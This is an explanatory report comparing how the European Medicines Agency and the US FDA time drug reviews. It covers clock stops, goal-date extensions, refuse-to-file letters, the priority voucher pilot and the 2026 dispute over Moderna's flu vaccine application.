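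The 2025 figures are consistent with this. Withdrawals rose from eight in 2024, by EMA's count, to 20 in 2025. Small and medium-sized companies withdrew six applications in 2025 and none in 2024. These numbers don't prove that the stricter policy caused any withdrawals, since companies also withdrew 18 applications in 2023, and the smaller ones filed more applications in 2025 than in 2024. But the reassuring report about refused companies covers only the early months of the policy.

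Enforcement probably explains some of the fall in 2025 and little of the earlier fall. EMA could settle much of the question by publishing, for every request, how much time the company asked for, how much it got and the outcome of the application, including withdrawals.

### What the stricter line means for companies

The industry's trade associations also asked for more detailed statistics on the length and nature of extension requests when they met EMA in November 2024. They don't appear to have objected to the stricter approach at that meeting. EMA's summary records that all parties found the work on its various reforms very useful, though a regulator's own minutes may omit some complaints.

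Companies were less keen on reforms that gave them more work. More than half of the companies EMA approached about the pilot declined to take part. Those that joined said the pre-filled reports took extensive effort and had to be completed in less than four weeks. They asked EMA to bring the form closer to the FDA's equivalent.

EFPIA's 2008 objection that some companies need longer to write good answers applies most strongly to small firms. In 2023, small firms made at least eight of the 23 recorded extension requests but accounted for only nine of the 77 medicines that EMA recommended. Their clock stops averaged 245 days that year and 333 in 2024. The 2024 average covers only seven medicines, so one or two difficult cases could have raised it a lot. Still, it is about three months longer than the 2009 policy normally allows for the two stops combined.

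## How does the FDA meet its goal dates without a clock stop?

The FDA's clock keeps running while companies answer questions, yet the agency meets nearly all its goal dates. It can do so because it may push a date back by three months, and because it can meet the date with either a refusal or an approval.

### The goals and when the count starts

In its *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, known as the commitment letter, the FDA promises to act on 90% of each type of application within a set time. The limit is 10 months for standard reviews and six months for priority reviews, which are for drugs that would significantly improve the treatment of a serious disease.

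| Application | Standard goal | Priority goal | Count starts | Wait from submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New molecular entity (an active ingredient the FDA has never approved) or new biological product | 10 months | 6 months | After a 60-day filing period | 12 or 8 months |
| Other new drug application, such as a new form of an approved ingredient | 10 months | 6 months | On receipt | 10 or 6 months |
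| New use for an approved drug | 10 months | 6 months | On receipt | 10 or 6 months |

FDA reviewers start work as soon as an application arrives, before the completeness check is finished, according to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*. For the newest drugs, this gives them two months of review time that doesn't count towards the goal.

### Questions without a pause

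FDA reviewers send questions, called information requests, at any point in the review, whereas EMA's committee saves its questions for two lists. None of the FDA's requests pauses the clock. If a company takes four weeks to answer, the reviewers can work on other parts of the dossier, but they have four weeks less to use the answer. The company has a strong incentive to answer quickly, because a question still open at the goal date can become a reason for refusal.

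This only works if the dossier is nearly complete at the start. The FDA encourages companies to meet with it at least two months before they apply, to agree on what a complete application will contain. A company may send a few minor items up to 30 days late, such as updated data on how long the drug keeps, but the full report of a main trial must be there on the first day. The FDA can refuse to file an incomplete application.

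The FDA also updates the company at several scheduled points during the review. Within 74 days of receiving the application, it sends a letter about any problems it found in the filing check. Around the middle of the review, it calls the company to describe significant issues and its preliminary thinking on safety. It then holds a late-cycle meeting with the company, generally at least three months before the goal date in a standard review and two months before it in a priority review. The timing differs if the FDA consults a committee of outside advisers.

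The FDA aims to finish its main reviews by the late-cycle meeting. A company that first learns of a serious problem at that meeting has time to reanalyse its data, but not to run another trial.

### How the goals fit the 180-day limit

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives the FDA 180 days after filing to approve a new drug or offer the company a hearing on whether it can be approved. For a new molecular entity, the priority goal of six months after the filing period nearly matches this limit, while the standard goal of 10 months exceeds it by about four.

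The Act allows a review period longer than 180 days if the FDA and the applicant agree to one. The user-fee goals are in effect such an agreement, although the FDA negotiated them with the industry as a whole. A company could in principle insist on the 180 days, but it would gain little, since the FDA could meet that deadline by proposing to refuse the drug.

The FDA's regulations also treat a company that receives a complete response letter as having agreed to extend the legal review period until it resubmits, withdraws or asks for a hearing. This is the closest American equivalent to a clock stop, but it begins only after the FDA has declined to approve the drug, and a resubmission gets a new goal date instead of the days left from the old one.

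### When the FDA extends a goal date

Under the commitment letter, a major amendment can extend the goal date by three months, or by two if the application is only for a manufacturing change. The report of a major new trial or a major reanalysis of a trial already in the dossier would qualify. The FDA can grant only one such extension per review cycle. It can also add three months if it finds it needs to inspect a factory the company failed to list.

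Except in rare circumstances, the FDA should extend the goal date only if the new information could resolve the remaining problems and lead to approval in the same cycle. An extension is therefore usually a good sign for the company.

The FDA's original goal date for aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, was 7 March 2021. Biogen answered an FDA request with further analyses and clinical data, which the agency treated as a major amendment, so it moved the date to 7 June 2021. It approved the drug that day, although its outside advisers had voted against the evidence in November 2020. The FDA also extended its date for tolebrutinib, Sanofi's drug for multiple sclerosis, from September to December 2025, but then declined to approve it.

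The extension has a fixed length, however quickly the company replies. In November 2026, six days before a decision was due on the kidney drug povetacicept, the FDA told Vertex Pharmaceuticals that the goal date would move from 30 November to 28 February 2027. According to Inquisitr's *FDA defers Vertex kidney drug decision for up to 3 months* (2026), the FDA had asked for information near the end of the review, and Vertex said it had answered promptly. The FDA counted the answer as a major amendment, which gave it up to three more months. Under European rules, a prompt answer would have kept the clock stop short.

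A review team running late could gain time by asking an unnecessary question, as it could with a European clock stop. Nothing in Vertex's account suggests that the FDA did this, but an outsider would find it hard to tell.

The FDA's tables of on-time decisions don't list extensions separately, but they allow a minimum estimate. The agency received 33 standard applications for new molecular entities and biological products in fiscal year 2024, which ended on 30 September 2024. A year later, their ordinary 12-month goal dates had all passed, but the FDA listed four of the 33 (12%) as still pending within their goal dates. It had almost certainly extended those four reviews. The true share is probably higher, since the FDA may have extended other reviews and finished them by then. The tables don't show how many extended reviews ended in approval.

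### Complete response letters and second cycles

A company that receives a complete response letter has to deal with every deficiency in it before it resubmits.

The FDA then aims to act within two months if the resubmission covers only small matters such as final labelling (class 1), and within six months if it covers anything more substantial (class 2). In fiscal year 2024 it received six class 1 and 47 class 2 resubmissions of original applications, so most had the six-month goal.

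The FDA's goal dates don't cover the time a company spends fixing its application. If the company does nothing for a year, the FDA may treat the application as withdrawn, but the company can ask for more time.

Second cycles are common. The FDA acted on almost all applications from fiscal year 2024 by their goal dates, but according to its preliminary figures, it approved 76% of the priority applications and 68% of the standard ones in the first cycle.

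The FDA may issue a complete response letter for reasons other than the drug itself, such as a fault inspectors found at the factory, even when the trials are convincing. The agency began publishing these letters in 2025, which let outsiders check what had gone wrong, but it now appears to have paused the practice (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). Without the letters, investors and patients have to rely on the company's account of why the FDA turned the drug down.

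### How a 10-month goal can become a 27-month wait

Suppose a company applies on 1 January 2027 for a standard review of a new molecular entity. It sends a major amendment, receives a complete response letter and needs six months to fix the application.

| Event | Date | Months since submission |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA receives the application | 1 Jan 2027 | 0 |
| The filing period ends and the clock starts | 2 Mar 2027 | 2 |
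| Original goal date | 2 Jan 2028 | 12 |
| Extended goal date, when the FDA sends a complete response letter | 2 Apr 2028 | 15 |
| The company resubmits | 2 Oct 2028 | 21 |
| The FDA approves the drug | 2 Apr 2029 | 27 |

The company waits 27 months, and the FDA records two decisions, both on time. Of those 27 months, 19 are active time (13 in the first cycle and six in the second), six are applicant time, and two are the filing period.

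A major amendment to the resubmission could add another three months, bringing the total wait to 30 months with the FDA still meeting every goal. A company that had to run a new trial might need years between review cycles.

This combination should be fairly unusual, because the FDA is supposed to extend a review only when approval looks possible. Without the extension, the same company would wait 24 months, twice the usual time for a standard decision.

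### What the on-time figures count

The FDA met all 10 of its review goals for applications and other submissions received in fiscal year 2024. By 30 September 2025, it had completed 120 of that year's original applications on time, five were overdue, and four were still pending but not yet due.

The FDA meets a goal when it acts on at least 90% of submissions of a given type by the goal date. Approvals, tentative approvals, complete response letters and withdrawals by the company all count as actions. The figures exclude applications that the FDA refused to file or that companies withdrew within 60 days.

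Manufacturing changes made up 87% of the submissions in the 2024 group, but the FDA has separate goals for them, so their large number can't obscure late decisions on new drugs.

For fiscal year 2025, the FDA was meeting eight of its 10 goals when it reported. The two shortfalls sound worse than they were, because each came from one overdue submission:

| Type of submission, fiscal year 2025 | Received | On time so far | Overdue | Best possible final result |
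|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority applications for drugs that are not new molecular entities | 8 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Resubmitted applications for new uses of approved drugs | 8 | 5 | 1 | 88% |

With only eight submissions, one late decision is enough to miss a 90% goal. The FDA could still meet the goal for priority applications, because it had not yet classified 13 others as standard or priority. If two of them became priority reviews and the FDA made every remaining decision on time, it would have met the deadline for nine out of 10, or 90%.

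The good results for 2025 are just as provisional. The FDA reported meeting its goal date every time for standard applications for new molecular entities and biological products, but it had acted on only four of 30. The difficult reviews may well be among the other 26, since an application with few problems is easier to finish early.

### What happens when the FDA misses a date

The 90% goals apply to groups of applications, so the FDA can miss the date for a particular drug and still meet its goal. In June 2025 it told KalVista Pharmaceuticals that it would miss the 17 June date for sebetralstat, a drug for hereditary angioedema, which causes attacks of severe swelling, citing a heavy workload and limited resources. It approved the drug within three weeks. It had also missed a 1 April date for Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine, which it approved in mid-May. Both applications fall in fiscal year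 2024, counting back 12 months from their goal dates, and the FDA met all 10 goals for that year.

If the FDA misses a goal date, the drug stays off the market and the agency continues the review without a new deadline. The FDA must still report its performance to Congress each year, with an analysis of the common causes of missed goals and a corrective action report.

Courts offer companies little help. In 1991 a federal appeals court agreed with Barr Laboratories, a maker of generic drugs, that the FDA was breaking the law by missing a 180-day deadline. But the court declined to order the agency to act, because moving Barr to the front of the queue would only have pushed other applicants back.

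Extensions can also keep a delayed decision from counting as a missed goal date. The FDA may decide on Vertex's kidney drug three months after the original goal date, but it will record the decision as on time if it acts by 28 February 2027.

Staffing is the obvious threat to the FDA's record. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 and was still recovering from a mass departure of staff the year before. The preliminary figures for 2025 stop in September of that year, so they show little about how well the remaining staff coped in 2026. The FDA's next annual report will give the final results for the 2025 group and the first results for 2026.

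### Decisions in one to two months

In June 2025, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced a much shorter target. Under the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme, the FDA promised selected companies a decision within one to two months of filing a complete application. To qualify, a product had to serve a national priority, such as responding to a public health crisis, moving drug production to the United States or making medicines more affordable (FDA, *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*).

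The target of 30 to 60 days covers only the review itself. FDA's *FAQs Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program* also describes a pre-submission period of about 60 days and a shortened completeness check, which the agency planned to finish in 14 to 21 days. Together, the three steps would take about 104 to 141 days. The company also sends parts of its dossier early, so reviewers can start reading before the official review begins. For a new molecular entity, the whole process would still be months shorter than the usual eight-month priority review.

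The programme did produce fast decisions. By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs that received them, according to McGovern (2026) in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*. For several drugs, the voucher brought approval forward by eight months or more.

It is hard to generalise from these results because the FDA chose the products. The first approval came in December 2025, only 54 days after the first vouchers, but it was for an antibiotic that the FDA had picked for its American manufacturing rather than its novelty. The FDA also approved daraxonrasib, a pancreatic cancer drug with a voucher, but the timeline was typical of breakthrough cancer treatments under existing procedures, so counting it as a success for the voucher would overstate what the programme added.

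American Action Forum's *Assessing the FDA's Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* also warned that the FDA might have to take experienced reviewers away from other drugs, including drugs for equally serious diseases. The on-time figures end two weeks before the FDA awarded its first vouchers, so they can't yet show whether this happened. The think tank added that Congress had never explicitly created the programme, and that critics saw the vouchers as a possible gift to politically favoured companies. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*.

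Reuters reported on 12 November 2026 that the FDA had shelved the programme, but the FDA's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services, said the pilot was continuing. McGovern reports that the FDA has awarded no new vouchers since Makary left in May. One source told Reuters that companies could still apply but that their applications were not progressing. The FDA's career scientists have taken back control of the review timelines for drugs that already have vouchers, so companies that planned around a two-month decision may now wait longer.

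### The renewal due in 2027

The FDA's authority to collect user fees expires on 30 September 2027. In August 2026 the agency published the terms it had negotiated with the industry for the next five years, and both main trade associations support them. The FDA must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026), and Congress must then pass a new law.

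*PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the proposed review goals are the same as the current ones. *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes the main change to the clock. The FDA would warn a company when factory inspection findings might lead to a complete response letter. The company could then ask for a meeting about its repairs, and the FDA could extend the goal date once, by three months.

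The new extension could save some companies a whole review cycle. Suppose inspectors find a fault shortly before the 12-month goal date, and the company needs three months to fix it. If the FDA sends a complete response letter at month 12, the company resubmits at month 15 and may wait until month 21 for a decision. With the extension, the FDA could approve the drug at month 15. The FDA would be on time in both cases, so its performance figures wouldn't show the improvement.

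The proposal also addresses late questions like the one Vertex received. If the FDA requested information after the late-cycle meeting, it would describe the issue behind the request. This would help the company answer usefully and would make an unnecessary question somewhat harder to justify.

Outside assessors would also study first-cycle reviews, including major amendments, extensions and the reasons for complete response letters. They would look for ways to reduce avoidable refusals and delays, and could show how often an extension leads to approval. Their interim report would be due by 31 March 2030 and their final report two years later, shortly before the new terms expire.

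## What happens when an application is too incomplete to review?

The FDA's on-time figures leave out the applications it refuses to file. The agency has 60 days after an application arrives to check whether its reviewers can assess it. If they can't, the agency sends a refuse-to-file letter, and the company must fix the application, abandon it or insist on a review anyway. Refusals are rare, but half of the medicines that the FDA initially refused to file and later approved took more than two years from first submission to approval.

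### The 60-day filing review

Under section 314.101 of the federal drug regulations, the FDA files an application if it is "sufficiently complete to permit a substantive review" (eCFR, *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*).

Most of the grounds for refusal are administrative. The FDA may refuse an application that lacks a completed form, an English translation, an environmental assessment, or a statement of whether the trials followed the rules on ethical review and informed consent. The broadest ground covers an application that "does not on its face contain information required" by law, including evidence that the drug is safe and works.

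The FDA can choose whether to refuse the application in all these cases. It must refuse only if the product falls under the separate law for biological products, or if another company's exclusive rights bar the application.

The FDA's *Good Review Practice* (2025), the manual for staff in its drug centre, describes the check. Specialists in each discipline go through the application with a checklist and meet by day 30 for a priority application or day 45 for a standard one. The director of the review division then decides. If the only problems are small, such as a missing financial disclosure form, the staff tell the company early so that it can fix them before day 60. They don't do this if larger problems will lead to a refusal anyway. The FDA can also split an application that covers several diseases and refuse only the incomplete parts.

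### Missing evidence and weak evidence

FDA's *SOPP 8404* (2024), the equivalent procedure for vaccines and other products in its biologics centre, describes a refusal as an early signal that the application has severe omissions. It is not a judgement on the medicine. A complete response letter, by contrast, follows a full review.

The drug centre's manual separates filing issues, which can justify a refusal, from review issues, which can't. If a company leaves out the main statistical analysis planned for its trial, that is a filing issue. A benefit that looks small is a review issue, because someone has to judge whether it outweighs the risks. According to the manual, many problems don't fit easily into either category, and the answer often depends on how large the deficiency is.

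Earlier advice can also make a flaw grounds for refusal. The FDA normally waits until the full review to judge whether a trial measured the right outcome, but it can refuse the application before then if it had told the company that the outcome was unacceptable. Similarly, the drug centre will refuse an application that rests on a single trial if it had told the company that it needed more than one, unless the company gives an adequate justification.

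### Filing over protest

A company that disagrees with a refusal has 30 days to ask for a meeting. If it still disagrees after the meeting, it can require the FDA to file and review the application, which is called filing over protest. For a new drug application, the regulation in the eCFR then sets the filing date at 60 days after the company asked for the meeting. If the FDA refuses an application 60 days after receiving it and the company asks for a meeting on day 90, the filing date is day 150, which is 90 days later than it would have been without the refusal.

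Having the FDA review an incomplete application as it stands is often quicker than repairing it, but the company gets a much worse review. FDA's *SOPP 8404.1* (2023) sets out the terms for the biologics centre. The review always follows the standard timetable, without the usual mid-cycle and late-cycle meetings. The FDA generally won't send the company questions or read new material that it submits. If the review ends in a complete response letter, any resubmission has no goal date and is reviewed when the FDA has the resources.

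The company also has to pay again. The FDA refunds 75% of the original fee after a refusal, then charges a new fee when the company resubmits the application, unless the company is exempt. The additional cost is about $1.2 million, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Refuse-to-File Letter for mRNA-based Vaccine BLA* (2026), and it applies whether the company has fixed the application or is protesting the refusal.

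### What the FDA refused from 2008 to 2017

Outsiders see few refuse-to-file letters, so the best evidence comes from a study by four FDA employees with access to the agency's internal database. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) covers 2,475 applications that companies sent to the drug centre from 2008 to 2017. The FDA refused 98 of them, or 4.0%. It refused 6.2% of applications for new drugs and 1.9% of those for new uses of approved drugs. It sent 103 letters in total because it refused five applications twice.

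Two investigators independently sorted the contents of every letter and found 644 reasons for refusal, with a median of four per letter:

| Subject | Reasons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing and quality | 125 | 19.4% |
| Safety in patients | 102 | 15.8% |
| Efficacy in patients | 94 | 14.6% |
| Other scientific and technical matters | 223 | 34.6% |
| Organisation of the application and legal requirements | 100 | 15.5% |

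The first four rows are the scientific reasons, which make up 84.5% of all reasons. Nearly half of the letters (46) included a problem with the evidence that the drug worked, and 27 included problems with both efficacy and safety.

In 27 letters, about a quarter, the FDA noted that the company hadn't followed advice it received before submitting. That advice most often concerned trial design (nine letters) or the drug's chemistry and manufacturing (seven).

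The investigators then checked what had become of the applications by July 2019:

| Outcome | Applications |
|---|---|
| The company resubmitted | 53 |
| The FDA approved the resubmitted application | 38 of the 53 |
| The company had neither resubmitted nor withdrawn | 37 |
| The company withdrew without resubmitting | 6 |
| The company filed over protest | 4, none approved |

The groups overlap slightly, since 53, 37, 6 and 4 add up to 100 rather than 98. For the 37 applications still unresolved, the median time since the first refusal was more than six years, so most had probably been abandoned.

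The median time from refusal to resubmission was 182 days, but 16 companies took more than a year. The 38 approved drugs took a median of 784 days from first submission to approval. This is far longer than the 60-day check, the median 182 days to resubmit and one standard review combined, which suggests that many of these drugs needed more than one review cycle after resubmission.

Chahal and colleagues estimate that these approvals took 16 to 18 months longer than the overall approval time for applications the FDA reviewed in 2018. They caution that this isn't a fair comparison, because they didn't match the refused applications with similar ones that the FDA accepted. A company that files an incomplete dossier may also have a weaker drug, so the refusal may not have caused all of the delay.

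The study has other limits. Sorting reasons into categories is partly subjective, although the two investigators agreed 91% of the time. The results can't be generalised to other kinds of application, including those for vaccines, which the biologics centre handles. Most importantly, the investigators recorded the reasons the FDA gave but didn't test whether those reasons were good ones. If a reviewer refused a readable dossier because it lacked a safety analysis, the study would count that as a scientific reason.

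In October 2025 the FDA reported that companies took an average of 426 days to resubmit refused applications for new molecular entities. A few very long delays can raise an average, and this one covers only such drugs, so it doesn't mean that repairs have become slower since the study.

### Who learns of a refusal

The FDA generally can't reveal a refusal while a drug remains unapproved, so investors, doctors and patients depend on the company to disclose it. In the study, companies disclosed 16 of the 103 letters and published none in full. They mentioned only 35 of the 644 reasons for refusal, even though the investigators counted a partial or general mention as disclosure. Companies mentioned 11 of the 196 reasons that concerned safety or efficacy.

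Companies with shares traded in the United States disclosed a third of their letters, while private companies disclosed one of 35. The FDA published redacted letters for 29 drugs after approving them, a median of 34 months after the refusal. By July 2019, 66 of the 103 letters were still secret.

Secrecy also keeps other companies from learning what an acceptable application looks like. An FDA report recommended in 2010 that the agency disclose each refusal and its contents at the time of issue, but the agency still wasn't doing so when the study appeared in 2021. According to Fierce Biotech, the FDA has since proposed a rule under which it would no longer presume that an application's existence is confidential. The proposal mainly concerns complete response letters, but it would weaken one of the arguments for keeping refusals secret.

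The FDA has published the checklists its reviewers use. The drug centre added them to its manual in October 2025, and the updated biologics procedure also includes checklists, as RAPS reported. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said "preventable procedural oversights" shouldn't delay drug applications.

The checklists should help a company that forgot an analysis or formatted its data badly, but they can't do much for one that never ran the necessary trial. Only 15.5% of the reasons for refusal in the study were organisational or legal, although a checklist could also catch some of the scientific ones, such as a missing statistical analysis. The FDA warns that the lists aren't necessarily comprehensive, so a company can complete every item and still receive a refusal.

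### Do refusals save time?

According to the FDA, refusing incomplete applications saves its reviewers' time and lets companies learn about serious problems early. Its draft guidance *Refuse to File* (2017) argues that drugs can reach approval sooner if companies don't have to wait until the end of a review cycle to learn what is missing.

Under the FDA's normal goal dates, refusing an application with a serious gap can lead to an earlier decision than reviewing it. Suppose a new molecular entity has a standard review and the company needs six months to supply a missing study. If the FDA refuses the application at month 2, the company resubmits at month 8 and can expect a decision at month 20. If the FDA instead accepts the application and sends a complete response letter at month 12, the company resubmits at month 18 and can expect a decision at month 24. The refusal saves four months, regardless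 of how long the company needs to supply the study.

This assumes that the missing study is the only obstacle. The FDA can list only the problems it finds in a 60-day check. The company may fix all of them and then receive a complete response letter about something else, whereas a full review the first time might have found everything at once. The long median time to approval in the study suggests that this happens fairly often.

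A refusal is also a poor choice if the company could have filled the gap during the review. If the company needed only two months to supply the missing material, the FDA could accept the application and still decide at month 12. If the FDA instead refused it at month 2, the company would resubmit at month 4 and wait until month 16 for a decision.

The time that refusals save reviewers is easier to see. In the study, companies hadn't resubmitted 45 of the 98 refused applications by July 2019. The FDA never had to fully review these, except for the few that companies filed over protest, so its staff could spend that time on applications that were ready.

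### Do refusals protect the FDA's record?

The less flattering explanation is that the FDA can use refusals to avoid review deadlines for difficult applications. The law firm King & Spalding criticises the lack of transparency about how the FDA uses refusals to delay reviews, though it advises companies that are fighting such decisions. The FDA does have an incentive to do this, because a refused application isn't counted in its on-time figures and gets a new goal date if the company resubmits it.

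The FDA's figures for fiscal year 2024 covered 129 original applications. If the FDA refused 6.2% of new applications that year, the same share as in the study, it would have turned away roughly eight or nine others. If it had accepted those and decided them all late, its best possible on-time rate for the year would have fallen from 96% to 90%. Refusals therefore can't turn a bad record into a good one, but they could help the FDA meet its 90% goals in a year when it would otherwise narrowly miss them.

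The study offers little sign that the FDA did this. It refused few applications, gave several reasons for most refusals, and had often warned the company beforehand. If it had refused many sound applications, we might expect some of the four that companies filed over protest to have succeeded, but none did. Four is a very small sample, though, and companies that file over protest have little chance to answer questions or add data during the review.

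A better test would be whether refusals become more common when reviewers are overloaded. The study doesn't break its results down by year or review division, and outsiders can't do so because most of the letters are secret. The FDA could publish refusal counts by year and division without naming any company or drug.

### The dispute over Moderna's flu vaccine

In February 2026 the FDA refused Moderna's application to sell mRNA-1010, a seasonal flu vaccine, to adults aged 50 and over, although the application looked complete by the usual standard. The main trial compared the vaccine with a standard-dose flu vaccine in more than 40,000 participants. Flu-like illness with a positive test occurred in 2.0% of those who received Moderna's vaccine and 2.8% of the others, according to AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet.

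In its letter of 3 February, the FDA said it was refusing the application for a single reason. The trial was not "adequate and well-controlled" because the comparison vaccine did not reflect the "best-available standard of care" in the United States. According to CIDRAP's *FDA reverses course, refuses to review Moderna’s application*, neither the federal rules on trial design nor the FDA's guidance on flu vaccines uses the phrase "best-available standard of care" about comparison vaccines, but US health authorities do recommend stronger flu vaccines as the preferred choice for people over 65. The FDA added that its decision matched the advice it had given Moderna before the study.

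Moderna (2026) published the letter in full, which no company in the 2008–2017 study had done, and quoted the FDA's earlier advice. In 2024 the FDA had recommended one of the stronger vaccines for participants over 65, but had also written that a standard-dose vaccine "would be acceptable". In August 2025 the FDA called the issue significant for the coming review and asked for further analyses. Moderna says that it supplied them, along with data from a separate trial against a high-dose vaccine, and that the FDA never warned it of a possible refusal.

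Both sides could cite the same advice, because the FDA had asked for a better comparison but had also accepted the one Moderna chose. Under the drug centre's manual, such a disagreement about trial design would normally be a review issue, since the FDA hadn't told the company that the design was unacceptable. The biologics centre, which handled the vaccine, similarly instructs staff in its own procedure to leave "nuances of study design" for a complete response letter.

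The FDA reasoned that a trial with the wrong comparison doesn't count as an adequate trial, so the application lacked one. But reviewers could use this argument to turn almost any serious criticism of a study into a claim that the study is missing. They could then refuse applications on disputed scientific grounds without doing the review that would settle the dispute.

The FDA also reached the decision in an unusual way. Vinay Prasad, the head of the biologics centre, signed the letter, although the centre's procedure is for the director of the relevant office to do so. BioSpace's *FDA’s Prasad Weathers Personal Controversy, Internal Strife Amid Moderna Imbroglio* cites a STAT News report that a review team was already in place and that David Kaslow, who ran the vaccine office, had written a memo opposing a refusal.

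The FDA reversed its decision about a week after Moderna made the refusal public. The two sides met, and Moderna amended its application to seek full approval for people aged 50 to 64 and accelerated approval for those 65 and over, with a further study in the older group after approval, according to CIDRAP's *Double-reverse*. An FDA advisory committee unanimously backed the vaccine in June. The FDA approved it for adults aged 50 and over on 5 August 2026, the goal date, CBS News' *FDA approves Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine after initial pushback* reported.

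The dispute doesn't seem to have delayed Moderna's review. The FDA has to send a refusal within 60 days, so Moderna can't have applied before 5 December 2025. Moderna had used a voucher for a priority review, which takes eight months from submission for a new biological product. The earliest normal goal date was therefore 5 August 2026, the date the FDA met.

The refusal did lead Moderna to agree to seek a more limited form of approval for older people and to run another study. But the FDA could have negotiated both during an ordinary review. Its reviewers were evidently able to assess the evidence, because they did so within six months. Few other companies could count on the same outcome, because Moderna had written advice to quote and enough public attention to make the refusal awkward for the FDA.

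### Immature applications in Europe

At validation, EMA checks whether an application meets formal requirements. For example, an application can't pass until the company has registered any new factory in EMA's database, according to EMA's advice to applicants.

A dossier can pass this check and still rest on immature data. The CHMP then has no direct equivalent of the FDA's refusal. Its first formal chance to respond is the list of questions on day 120, after its assessors have done the first round of work.

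The new EU law should let the CHMP step in sooner, by suspending a poor or immature application within 90 days of validation. A suspension can come later than an American refusal, when the assessors know much more about the dossier. On the present timetable, both teams send in their first reports around day 80, which would leave the committee about ten days to act on them. The committee can also consider the quality of the data openly, whereas the FDA has to argue that something is missing. A European version of the Moderna dispute would therefore be about whether the trial was good enough to assess, which was the real disagreement in the American case.

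A suspension also leaves the application open while the company finishes its evidence, so it works more like an early clock stop than a refusal. It would save the assessors the last month of the first round, but if EMA grants long suspensions, companies could keep filing early and treat the suspension as extra time. To discourage that, EMA would have to set short deadlines for fixing applications and close the applications of companies that miss them.

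## Do clock stops hide how long a review takes?

Clock stops don't hide the length of a review for most medicines that reach the market, because anyone can work out from EMA's assessment reports how long the agency stopped the clock. But the figures that regulators and reporters most often quote leave those days out.

People who say that clock stops hide delay may mean that regulators keep the stopped days secret, publish them but leave them out of the headline figure, or blame the wrong party for them. Secrecy is mainly a problem for applications that fail, while misleading headline figures are common. Blame is the hardest to settle, because the clock stops in the same way whether the regulator asked an unnecessary question or the company had not finished a trial.

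### Adding up the days

Elapsed time in Europe is a sum of four parts:

*validation + active time + clock stops + the Commission's decision*

For Rezdiffra, that was 17 + 211 + 265 + 60 = 553 days. In the United States, the sum depends on how many times the company has to apply:

*filing period + first review cycle + (gap + next review cycle, for each resubmission)*

The total for the invented American drug with one resubmission was 2 + 13 + (6 + 6) = 27 months. For drugs whose count starts on receipt, the first cycle already includes the filing period.

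Because the FDA's clock doesn't pause for questions, its review cycles include some applicant time, while European active time includes almost none.

EMA's count leaves out both clock stops and the administrative stage after the committee's opinion. *Hurdles and delays in access to anti-cancer drugs in Europe* (Ades, Zardavas and colleagues, 2014) describes 20 cancer drugs that Europe approved between 1995 and 2004. Clock stops averaged 119 days for these drugs, and the administrative stage averaged 117. That stage now takes roughly half as long.

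### Are the stopped days secret?

EMA publishes yearly averages, and its assessment reports usually say when the clock stopped and restarted, so researchers can reconstruct the stops for each medicine. *Impact of regulatory measures on the approval timelines* does this for gene, cell and tissue therapies. The median total stop was 164 days, and the range was 26 to 1,351 days. A therapy whose clock stopped for 1,351 days (3.7 years) could still have met the 210-day limit.

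Researchers can also use EMA's data to separate the parts of the wait. *European priority review vouchers for neglected disease product development*, for instance, uses EMA's figures on active time, clock stops and authorisation time to estimate how much sooner a faster review would bring a product to market.

Outsiders know much less about failed applications. Pennings, Boruah and Zwiers studied 47 full applications for new medicines that failed in Europe between 2021 and 2025 (*Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals*, 2026). The CHMP gave 16 of them a negative opinion, and companies withdrew the other 31 before the CHMP gave an opinion. EMA's reports on withdrawn applications don't give the length of the clock stops. Sometimes even the submission date was missing, and Pennings and colleagues had to find it in the trade press, a company's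 annual report or a press release.

Ten companies withdrew their applications after answering the CHMP's second list of questions, an average of 536 days after applying. One withdrew after 947 days. Outsiders can't tell how much of that time EMA spent on the applications and how much the companies spent on their answers.

The United States has a similar blind spot for refused applications, since companies disclose few refuse-to-file letters.

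### How European and American reviews compare

The gap is largest for cancer drugs. *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials* (Lythgoe, Desai and colleagues, 2022) counts the calendar days from submission to authorisation for the 89 new cancer drugs that both the FDA and the EU approved from 2010 to 2019. The median was 200 days at the FDA and 426 in the EU. In the EU, it took 363 days to reach the CHMP's opinion, and the Commission's decision added about two months.

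Broader samples give similar totals for Europe but longer ones for the FDA. *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays* (Papanicolas and colleagues, 2026) covers 241 drugs that at least one of the two agencies approved between 2014 and 2018, and reports a median review time of 9.6 months at the FDA and 14.1 months in Europe. *An Evaluation of the Swissmedic Regulatory Framework for New Active Substances* (Bujar, Dalla Torre di Sanguinetto and colleagues, 2023) reports medians of 244 days at the FDA and 428 days in Europe for approvals from 2019 to 2021. The figures for 2024 were 356 and 430 days, according to an analysis by the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS) described in *Japan's PMDA had shortest review times for new drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2025).

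The gap was much smaller in the 2000s. The Scientist reported that Yale researchers found a median review time of 322 days at the FDA and 366 at the EMA for drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, even though far more American applications needed several reviews.

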